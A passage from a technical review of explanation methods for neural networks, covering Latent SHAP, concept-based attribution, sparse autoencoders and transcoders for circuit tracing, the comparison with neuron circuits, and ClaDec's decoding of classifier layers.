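The first mixture in that example matches the description exactly and has a prediction of 0.9, yet the estimate is only 0.65. The explanation given here is inferred from the formula as printed and is not a finding of Bitton and colleagues. They define proximity as $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is a width that the user chooses, so proximity always lies between 0 and 1. The softmax then takes the exponential of proximity, which limits the largest possible weight to $e^1/e^0$, or about 2.7, times the smallest. A perfect match among 200 samples therefore gets at most 1.3% of the total weight, compared with 0.5% if all the samples counted equally. This moves every estimate towards the average prediction.

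The features $a$ and $b$ from the decoder example show the size of the effect. If the background contains each of the four combinations (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) once, with model outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2, every description has an exact match. With a width of 1, the formula estimates 1.23 for (1, 1), 0.77 for (0, 0) and 1 for the other two. Both features then score 0.23, although the correct score for each is 1. A narrower width raises the scores slightly, but no width gets them above 0.30.

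A small change, applying the softmax directly to $-D^2/\sigma^2$, would remove this ceiling. Each sample's weight would then be proportional to its proximity, and the estimates would approach the right values as the width narrowed. Bitton and colleagues may have used a version like this in their experiments. Their paper doesn't link to code that would settle the point, and its formulas are imprecise in at least one other place. The weight printed for the linear model in the last phase contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined, when all the features are present.

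A Python module with the same name does not settle the question either, because it uses a different method that requires a decoder. Its documentation, *Source code for shap_enhanced.explainers.LatentSHAP*, cites Bitton and colleagues but describes training an autoencoder on time series and computing SHAP scores for the code by running the decoder and then the model. The module then multiplies those scores by the decoder's derivatives to get scores for the original inputs, which can change the total score. For example, if the decoder is $x = 2z$ and the model returns $x$, moving $z$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by 1 and gives the latent a score of 1. The derivative is 2, so the input gets a score of 2.

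### A simulated test with a known inverse

Bitton and colleagues tested their Latent SHAP estimates in a setting where an exact inverse exists. They drew 1,000 samples with eight correlated features and labelled a sample 1 if the first four features summed to more than the last four. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on half of the samples, and it reached 98.2% accuracy on the other half. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the data into new coordinates, as the mapping to "readable" features. Because they kept all eight coordinates, this rotation can be reversed without loss. They then compared Latent SHAP's explanation, computed without the inverse, with a reference explanation from Kernel SHAP, which used it.

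The measure of agreement was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores point in the same direction. With 200 background samples and an undisturbed mapping, the mean over 500 test examples was 0.93. Other tests added random noise to each new coordinate, in proportion to that coordinate's standard deviation. With noise below 15% of the standard deviation and more than 100 background samples, the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.9. More noise reduced it further, and reduced it faster when the background set was small.

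The comparison method in this experiment computed SHAP scores for the original eight features and passed them through PCA as though they were data, and it performed very poorly. The features $a$ and $b$ show why scores can't be converted this way. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ stays at 0, the model's inputs are (1, 1) and their scores are 1 and 0. Applying the rule that turns inputs into $a$ and $b$ to those scores gives $a$ and $b$ a score of one half each, even though $b$ never changed.

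A similarity of 0.93 is good for eight features but still allows sizeable errors. Scores of 2 and 1 have a similarity of 0.95 to scores of 1 and 1, yet the two explanations would give a reader different ideas of the model. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the scores. In the example with four background samples, the estimated scores of 0.23 and 0.23 have a similarity of exactly 1 to the correct scores of 1 and 1. The experiment therefore does not rule out severe shrinkage. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the model's output would test for it directly. In that example, the sum is 0.47 and the change is 2.

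The PCA mapping is also easier than the cases for which Bitton and colleagues designed the method, because each set of eight coordinates belongs to exactly one input, whereas many photographs can share the same list of facial features. Since the reference used an exact inverse, the experiment does not compare Latent SHAP with a trained decoder, which would have made its own errors.

### The test on faces

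For a realistic case, Bitton and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of some 200,000 celebrity photographs in which people have marked 40 features as present or absent. They trained one network to predict the feature "attractive" and another to predict the remaining 39, which served as the mapping $h$. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were 78.5% and 82.7% respectively. Latent SHAP needed no decoder here, but it did need a second large network and hand-made labels for 180,000 training photographs. When the second network mislabels a feature, the error has much the same effect as the noise in the simulation.

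No exact inverse exists for photographs, so Bitton and colleagues relied on judgement to evaluate the explanations. They compared the readable scores with SHAP's coloured map of important pixels and found the scores more informative. They also found that a face classified as attractive received high positive scores for a few features, while one classified as unattractive received small negative scores for many. The scores varied with the size of the background set. In one photograph, "high cheekbones" ranked seventh in importance, at −0.04, with 50 background samples. With 150 samples, its score was closer to zero and it was no longer in the top nine.

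The Latent SHAP paper also compares the scores over many photographs with the correlations in the labels. In CelebA, heavy makeup is correlated with the label "attractive", and Latent SHAP gave it higher scores when it was present. Being male is correlated with the opposite label, and its scores matched that correlation. But this agreement doesn't show which features the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier responds only to lipstick, and half of the people in the background data wear both lipstick and heavy makeup while the other half wear neither. The edited description "heavy makeup, no lipstick" is equally close to both groups, so the estimated prediction falls halfway between them. Lipstick and makeup then each receive half the credit, even with a perfectly sharp weighting. These scores would agree with the correlations in the data even though the classifier ignores makeup.

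A good decoder would do better here because it could draw a heavily made-up face with bare lips, and the classifier's output for that picture would show that makeup does not matter. But a decoder trained on the same photographs, which include no such face, may add lipstick whenever it adds makeup. The advantage of decoding therefore depends on whether the decoder can produce combinations absent from the data. Latent SHAP can test such a combination only when a mixture of pixels happens to produce it.

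*Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach et al., 2025), published in the journal *Machine Learning* in September 2025, adds a quantitative test on dSprites, a standard set of drawings of simple shapes with known size and position, and applies Latent SHAP to language and cybersecurity as well as images. Malach et al. also stress that Latent SHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it works even on a model that a company offers as a closed service. Other methods that explain models through readable concepts typically need access to the model's internals.

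### Models that predict from readable latents

Someone still building the model can avoid the inverse mapping by making the prediction depend on readable latents. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (Klein, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) trains an autoencoder whose latents are meant to be disentangled, so that each responds to a single property of the image. A small prediction network then takes the latents as its only input. An ordinary attribution method applied to this network can score each latent for a prediction without any picture. The decoder only helps people interpret the latents, by letting them vary one latent and see what changes in the decoded pictures, such as the thickness of a digit.

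Attributing a latent to pixels can partly replace even that use of the decoder. Disentangling the latents makes the decoded pictures less sharp, and Klein and colleagues suggest that a user who can't interpret the pictures should attribute the latent to the pixels of the original image instead, which requires only the encoder. In the digit example, all the white parts of the digit had positive scores for the thickness latent, and the empty area around the digit had negative scores.

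Their study of retina scans illustrates what scores for latents can add to scores for pixels. Many of the scans have cut edges from which a network could recognise the patient, a shortcut that would fail on new patients. For a healthy eye, one pixel map marked areas at the top and bottom of the scan, where such edges lie, which suggested that the network was using them. But the two most important latents controlled the brightness and curvature of the outer retinal layer, and the separate latent for the cut edges mattered less. A developer who trusted the pixel map might have cropped the scans unnecessarily and made the diagnoses worse.

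Klein and colleagues present these examples as qualitative evidence, since a person has to decide what each latent means. Using the readable code also means predicting less accurately than other designs do. Like the edited faces, the latents have trouble separating features that always occur together. In one test, the colour of a digit matched its identity in every training image, and the encoder put both into a single latent. No attribution method could then have shown whether the prediction depended on colour or shape. When the training data contained exceptions, the encoder captured other features too, and the prediction network used them.

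This design doesn't help with an existing classifier that takes pixels as input. Most users who want readable scores have such a classifier, so researchers have kept looking for alternatives to a purpose-built decoder.

### Generating, retrieving or hiding a concept

A generative model trained for another purpose can serve as the decoder, so the user doesn't have to train one for each new classifier or label thousands of images. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a text-to-image diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by a written description. A vision-language model first lists candidate features for the domain in a hierarchy from general to specific. The diffusion model then edits the pictures feature by feature, and a search procedure keeps the edits that most affect the classifier's output, taking into account the joint effects of several features.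 The diffusion model is still a separately trained decoder, however, and its edits can also change features other than the requested one. If removing a smile also makes the face look older, the method attributes the effect of both changes to the smile.

With text, an explanation method can look for a real example instead of generating one. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations of language models, includes methods of this kind, known as matching. To estimate the effect of changing one concept in a text, matching retrieves texts that have the desired value of that concept and are otherwise as similar as possible. One version compares the overall meaning of the texts. Another compares their remaining concepts, which a smaller fine-tuned language model predicts because the explanation method has no access to the correct labels. The benchmark uses the three best matches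 for both versions, following earlier work that found several matches better than one.

Matching uses the same idea as Latent SHAP but concentrates the weight on far fewer examples. Each of the three texts can count for about a third of the estimate, whereas the printed softmax gives a perfect match among 200 samples a weight of about 1%. Retrieval is again weak for combinations of features that nobody has written about or photographed, because the nearest real example differs in other respects and the estimate includes the effect of those differences.

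An explanation method doesn't need to work with pixels if the classifier has two stages, an encoder that turns the image into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents it) and a final part that reads only the embedding. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) computes each concept's value as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. There are far fewer concepts than numbers, so many embeddings share the same concept values and the mapping has no inverse. The method therefore samples several embeddings that fit the known concepts, rather than using a decoder to pick one, and runs the final part of the classifier on each. It then tests whether knowing one more concept changes the distribution of the outputs. The sampling procedure is nonparametric and uses stored examples instead of a trained generator. The result is a statistical test of whether the concept matters given the others,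 which is less informative than a Shapley score but accounts for the ambiguity of the inverse.

Another approach switches off parts of the explained model instead of changing the picture. *CE-FAM* (2025) associates each concept with several of the model's channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern across the image. It masks those channels and measures how far the classification score falls. For one image, the masking showed that the concept "fish" contributed heavily to the score. The method needs no decoder, but it does need access to the model's internals. As in the CelebA test, the contributions were evaluated qualitatively because nobody knows the correct values.

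*Hide and Seek* (2026) needs only the classifier's outputs, and it replaces the labelled photographs of Latent SHAP with SigLIP, an existing model that represents images and texts in a common space. The user names a concept in ordinary words, such as "smiling". SigLIP turns the words into a vector and divides the photograph into square patches, and the method hides the patches that match the concept. It bases the concept's score on the difference between the classifier's predictions with the concept visible and hidden. When scoring a concept across many images, the method lowers the score if the concept's effect varies erratically from one image to the next, which can happen when SigLIP represents the concept badly or the images don't contain it.

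*Hide and Seek* does not use a decoder to generate the edited face, but one still has to choose what replaces the hidden patches. With a decoder, one can compare a smiling mouth with an unsmiling one, while *Hide and Seek* compares a smiling mouth with a covered one, and the cover also removes any lipstick. For earrings the two comparisons are nearly the same, because an ear without an earring looks much like an ear with the earring painted over. Age shows in many parts of the face, so covering every patch that reveals it would leave little of the face to classify.

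## Features found by sparse autoencoders, and the alternative of using neurons

The methods for explaining a face classifier start from a concept that someone has already named, such as "smiling". Researchers who study language models often do not know in advance which concepts to test, so they extract candidates from the model's internal activity and name them afterwards. They usually extract them with a sparse autoencoder, which has a trained decoder.

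### Why researchers train sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. The model's individual neurons are the obvious units to score, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, so a reader who sees an accurate score for one of these neurons still learns little about what the model responded to. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation that a model that represents more concepts than it has neurons must spread each concept over many neurons.

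A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity $h$ in terms of a much larger set of latents, only a few of which are active at a time. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

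ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when one latent becomes active. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the latents' activations and pushes most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a version called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the second term. They trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

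Jung and colleagues fitted an encoder to a t-SNE map using the map's coordinates as targets, but a sparse autoencoder has no such targets for its latents. Without the reconstruction term, training would set every latent to zero, so the decoder shapes the latents even if an explanation never uses the decoder.

### How a decoder column enters the score

Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to $h$, and let $d_i$ be the decoder column of latent $i$. Raising the latent's activation by a small amount moves the reconstruction along $d_i$, which changes the output at a rate of $d_i \cdot g$. The latent's contribution is therefore

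$$s_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

The gradient comes from the explained model's later layers, and the decoder column connects the latent to them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use the same product with a minus sign to estimate how switching the latent off would change the output. For greater accuracy, they average the gradient over ten points, as in Integrated Gradients.

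Tracing a latent back to the input tokens still uses only the encoder, here applied after the model's earlier layers.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, its activity is $h = (3, 2)$, and the later layers compute $h_1 + 2h_2$. The output is 7 and its gradient with respect to $h$ is (1, 2). Two latents are active, with encoder rows (0.7, −0.3) and (0.4, 0.4). The encoder has no bias terms, so their activations are 1.5 and 2.

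| Part of the activity | Activation | Direction | Direction · gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 1.5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Latent 2 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Not reconstructed | – | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the decoder column of latent 2 were (0.8, 0.6) instead, the latent's score would fall from 4.4 to 4, even though the explained model and the encoder were unchanged. The attribution to tokens would stay the same. If the first token contributed (2, 0) to the layer's activity and the second contributed (1, 2), they would account for 0.8 and 1.2 of latent 2's activation with either decoder column.

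The scores for the layer's own coordinates are 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 2 = 4. They add up to 7 with no remainder, and computing them doesn't require a decoder.

### The error term

The last row of the table is the error term, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$. The decoder returns (2.7, 1.6) instead of (3, 2), and the missing part contributes 1.1 to the output. Without it, the latent scores add up to 5.9. The error makes up less than 2% of the squared length of $h$ but 16% of the output, because the later layers are sensitive to the missing direction. A low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that the latents account for most of the output.

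Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found that the autoencoders' errors made up 1–15% of the variance in its activity. They score each error term alongside the latents, so that the total still describes the original model. The model's performance fell sharply when they removed the error terms for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. It fell less when they removed those for the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the MLP layers, which contain the neurons and process each token separately. A high score for an error term does not explain anything to a reader, since the error is a mixture of everything the autoencoder missed.

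When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's activity in GPT-4 with their largest autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder still scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares this damage with the damage from setting the layer's activity to zero. Zeroing the layer is so harmful that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

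Adding latents may not remove all of the error. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a linear function of the layer's activity can predict much of the error, but a nonlinear part remains. This part worsens the model's predictions in proportion to its size, and it appears to contain fewer unlearned features than the linearly predictable part.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

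A circuit is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Tracing one through sparse autoencoders is difficult because the model's MLP layers lie between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a latent typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They use a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active latents. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the training loss as

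$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{y} - \mathrm{MLP}(h) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity, whereas a transcoder is a surrogate for the layer's computation. This doesn't seem to make the reconstruction worse. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two on an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell], with the same architecture and training setup. In all six places tested, the transcoders balanced sparsity and accuracy about as well as the autoencoders or slightly better.

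Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP layers at once with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which were limited to those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

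Since the replacement often fails, they correct it for each prompt they want to explain. They add the errors back and hold the attention patterns and the normalisation steps at the values they had on that prompt. The corrected version matches the original output exactly, and one latent's direct influence on another becomes linear. In the simplest case, where nothing lies between the source latent $s$ and the later latent $t$, the influence is

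$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s$ its decoder column and $e_t$ the encoder row of the later latent. The full formula also sums over the paths through attention and over the layers to which the source contributes. With an activation of 2, a decoder column of (0.6, 0.8) and an encoder row of (1, 0), the influence is 1.2. The alternative column (0.8, 0.6) gives 1.6. The decoder therefore affects the connections within a circuit as well as the final scores.

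An attribution graph draws these influences as arrows between nodes, which represent tokens, latents, error terms and possible outputs. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. In one example, the model is given the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and completes it with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote the right initials, and from those latents to the output.

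A replacement model can match the original's output on a prompt but work differently, so Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model along a latent's direction and checked whether the other latents and the output changed as the graph predicted. The changes generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. The graphs also left out why attention moves information from one token to another, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

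### Circuits made of neurons

Whether all this training is necessary depends on how well the model's own neurons do on the same tasks. Marks and colleagues compared the two on subject-verb agreement, where a model must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They measured a circuit's faithfulness, a form of fidelity, by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything averaged, then

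$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model has a preference of 4 and the averaged model has 0, a circuit that keeps a preference of 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Marks and colleagues caution that counting an error term as equal to a neuron is unfair, because an error term covers the missing activity of a whole layer.

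Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a different result on the same benchmark with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and replacing those neurons' activations with their averages removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The neuron circuits were about as small as those built from the latents of publicly available sparse autoencoders, even though the autoencoder circuits could include error terms. The researchers found each circuit with 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs.

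Two changes account for most of the difference. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of the activity they examined, including MLP layer outputs. An MLP layer mixes its neurons to produce its output, so Arora and colleagues score the neurons before this mixing. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other change was the attribution method. With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than latent circuits. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values when computing gradients and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for Integrated Gradients. They still tested the resulting circuits on the original model. In further tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons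 were also competitive with latents.

These results concern a narrow grammatical task, but Arora and colleagues also examined questions that require two steps of reasoning. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They picked out 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups in an earlier study based on cross-layer transcoders. Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

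One reason the two approaches find similar circuits may be that many learned latents are close copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 public transcoders for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such latents made up 6% to 37% of all latents, depending on the model's size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of the activations.

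Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how small changes to an MLP layer's input affect the output of the original layer and of its transcoder. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's alignment with the original layer was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The latents that match neurons scored the same on their own, while the remaining latents scored only about 0.05. The test does not cover larger interventions, but it suggests that most of the transcoder's fidelity comes from directions the model already has.

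Scoring neurons takes no training, but replacing a full MLP layer with a few neurons does. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer, the model's predictions became much worse. They had to train a linear map on the remaining output before the neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did. Even then, the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of public transcoders also scored higher than neurons on a standard measure of how much of the behaviour the graph explains.

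### Latents that change with the random seed

Neurons are part of the model being explained, so everyone who studies that model works with the same ones, whereas an autoencoder's latents depend on a training run that starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,000 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

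Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap between runs increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. An earlier study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that training was robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that this study used smaller autoencoders with the basic ReLU design, which they found to be more stable than TopK.

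Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is more encouraging than the result for Pythia, but the dictionary is smaller and the researchers compared only decoder directions. About 52% of the latents appeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. With the basic design, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but it explained 83% of the layer's variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar sparsity.

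The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still did far less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional region of the layer's activity from run to run, although they divided it up differently.

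Such a difference changes the scores in the two-coordinate example. One autoencoder might express the activity (1, 1) through two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another might use one latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 1.41. With the gradient (1, 2), the first gives scores of 1 and 2, and the second gives a single score of 3. Both total 3, but the causes in the two explanations are different.

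Adding latents to a transcoder does not necessarily yield more reproducible ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders at different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the latents that recurred across two seeds. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Latents in the transcoder | Recurring latents | Share of all latents | Share of recurring latents that match a neuron |
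|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | about 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

A transcoder about 30 times larger has only a little more than twice as many recurring latents. The layer itself has 20,480 units, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately as Shabalin and Piotrowski do. However, part of the instability may come from incomplete training, because many of the latents that match no neuron had barely moved from their random starting directions. This was less true of active latents in a different type of transcoder.

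### Readability, and what each side concedes

Latents are still often easier to understand than neurons. Human raters in the study by Marks and colleagues found them significantly more interpretable, although the study used neurons in the looser sense. In automated tests by Shabalin and Piotrowski, the texts that activated a neuron most strongly were about as consistent as those for a latent, but neurons did noticeably worse when the tests included weaker activations.

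Transcoders are also better than neurons at isolating specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases and found that the best transcoder latent responded most strongly to the phrase itself for 75.6% of them, while the best neuron did so for almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings were active, whereas the transcoder had latents specifically for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski accept that a transcoder can clarify such cases but are unsure whether the model itself uses these more specific concepts.

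Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Automatic descriptions of neurons help only partly. One neuron in their agreement circuit responds to plural subjects when its activation is negative, but its automatic description mentions only references to objects or concepts.

Ameisen and colleagues think the clearer and smaller circuits justify the considerable resources needed for training, but they agree that applying the same tracing method to MLP neurons can produce useful insights. Paulo and Belrose regard sparse autoencoder latents as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but reject the idea that they are a complete list of the features it uses.

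Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried initializing a transcoder's encoder with neuron directions instead of random ones. After training, 92% of the latents had encoder directions similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% after random initialization, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. This method still requires a trained decoder, but it ties most of the latents to neurons in the model being explained.

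## Reconstructing the input from a layer of the model

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity, which is still a list of numbers. Researchers can also train a decoder to turn that activity back into the model's input, which is a picture if the model classifies images. The argument for this is that a heat map, an image coloured by attribution scores, shows which pixels matter but not what information the classifier took from them. It may highlight a girl's face without showing whether the classifier relied on her skin colour or on the shape of her nose and eyes. A picture decoded from a layer could show which of these details the layer has kept, much as a large reconstruction error shows what a t-SNE map has lost.

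### A classifier as the encoder

*Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) introduced ClaDec (classifier-decoder). The method keeps a trained classifier fixed and trains a decoder to reconstruct each image from the activations of one of the classifier's layers. Once trained, the decoder needs only one forward pass for each new image.

Decoders often produce blurred pictures, and a reader unaware of this could blame the classifier for the blur. Schneider and Vlachos therefore also train an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture. Its encoder has the same layers as the classifier, but is trained with its decoder to reconstruct images. A full explanation consists of the original image, the reconstruction from the classifier's layer and the reconstruction from this reference autoencoder. A flaw in the classifier's reconstruction counts as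 evidence about the classifier only if the reference reconstruction does not share it.

In pictures of handbags, neither the reference reconstruction nor the one from the classifier's last layer showed the bags' detailed texture, so the decoder could have caused that loss. The reference did reproduce the shades of grey, while the reconstruction from the classifier did not and looked more like a standard handbag. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier does not use precise grey tones to recognise these bags.

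Decoding several layers can also help to locate a mistake. In one example, the classifier mistook a sandal for another kind of shoe. By the third layer from the end, the reconstruction had lost the sandal's dark openings and looked like a sneaker. For a sandal that the classifier recognised, the openings were still visible at that layer.

An extended version of the method lets the user make the pictures depend more strongly on the classifier. If $\hat{X}$ is the decoder's picture of image $X$, $C$ is the classifier, $Y$ is the true class and $\ell$ is the classification loss, the decoder is trained to minimise

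$$\mathcal{L}(X) = (1 - \alpha)\sum_i (X_i - \hat{X}_i)^2 + \alpha\,\ell\big(C(\hat{X}),\, Y\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, only resemblance to the original matters. With $\alpha = 1$, the decoder can produce any image that the classifier assigns to the right class, and the results are unrecognisable to people. At intermediate values, the images move towards a typical member of the class. For example, handbag handles vary in shape when $\alpha$ is near 0 and become fairly uniform when it is large.

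The second term uses the true class $Y$ rather than the classifier's prediction. When the classifier is wrong about a training image, this term rewards the decoder for a picture that hides the mistake. Replacing $Y$ with the prediction would avoid this.

### Results on small networks

ClaDec is early work on small networks. Its main experiments, from 2020, used the convolutional network VGG-5 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Schneider and Vlachos enlarged the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 32 by 32.

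They measured fidelity by training a new classifier on the decoded pictures. They reasoned that a faithful explanation of a good classifier should help another classifier learn the same task. The table gives averages over five runs, with $\alpha = 0$.

| Decoded layer | Reconstruction loss, ClaDec | Reconstruction loss, reference | New classifier's accuracy, ClaDec | New classifier's accuracy, reference |
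|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 28.6 | 8.48 | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| Third from last | 4.56 | 3.63 | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| Fifth from last | 1.93 | 1.87 | 87.8% | 87.5% |

The pictures reconstructed from the classifier's last layer resemble the originals much less than the reference's pictures do, but they work better as training data. Schneider and Vlachos take this to mean that the classifier has kept the right information. At the fifth layer from the end, the differences in resemblance and in usefulness for training are both smaller than the variation between runs.

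The largest advantage did not recur in the extended study, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022). With the larger VGG-11 on the same clothing images, the new classifier reached 90.5% on pictures from the last layer and 91.7% on pictures from the reference. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, it reached 38.9% on pictures from the last layer of a ResNet, another type of convolutional network, and 50.8% on pictures from the reference. ClaDec still scored slightly higher than the reference at most earlier layers.

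Whichever layer is used, pictures can also score well on the accuracy measure without showing why the classifier made its prediction. For example, the last layer holds one number per class, so a decoder could draw the same standard handbag whenever the classifier predicts "handbag". A new classifier trained on such pictures would do about as well as the original, but a reader could learn from them only what the classifier predicted.

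Raising $\alpha$ has a similar effect. The values below come from the 2022 paper, which corrects the labels of a table that the 2020 paper printed with the weights in reverse order.

| $\alpha$ | Reconstruction loss | New classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% |

A weight of 0.9 gives nearly all of the gain in accuracy and increases reconstruction loss by 11%. At a weight of 1, the pictures score highest on this measure of fidelity but are useless to a human reader.

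### The user study and the comparison with heat maps

For the extended paper, Schneider and Vlachos asked 59 members of the public to compare original clothing images with ClaDec's reconstructions from the second-to-last layer of VGG-11. Most had no background in the subject, and 49 did not know what deep learning was. Each person described five pairs in their own words, giving 295 answers. About 66% of the answers mentioned the overall shape, 40% a specific feature, 29% colour or grey tone, and 24% pattern or texture. The researchers judged 98% of the answers valid. In a few cases, participants could recognise the garment only in the reconstruction.

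These results show that people without training can describe what differs between two pictures, but not that they understood the classifier, since nobody asked them to predict its behaviour. The instructions mentioned shape, texture and grey tone, which may have prompted those answers. Participants did not see the reference autoencoder's pictures, because the researchers wanted to keep the task simple and chose a case where the reference was close to the original. The study therefore did not test whether lay people can use the three-way comparison the method depends on. It also had no group that worked with heat maps instead.

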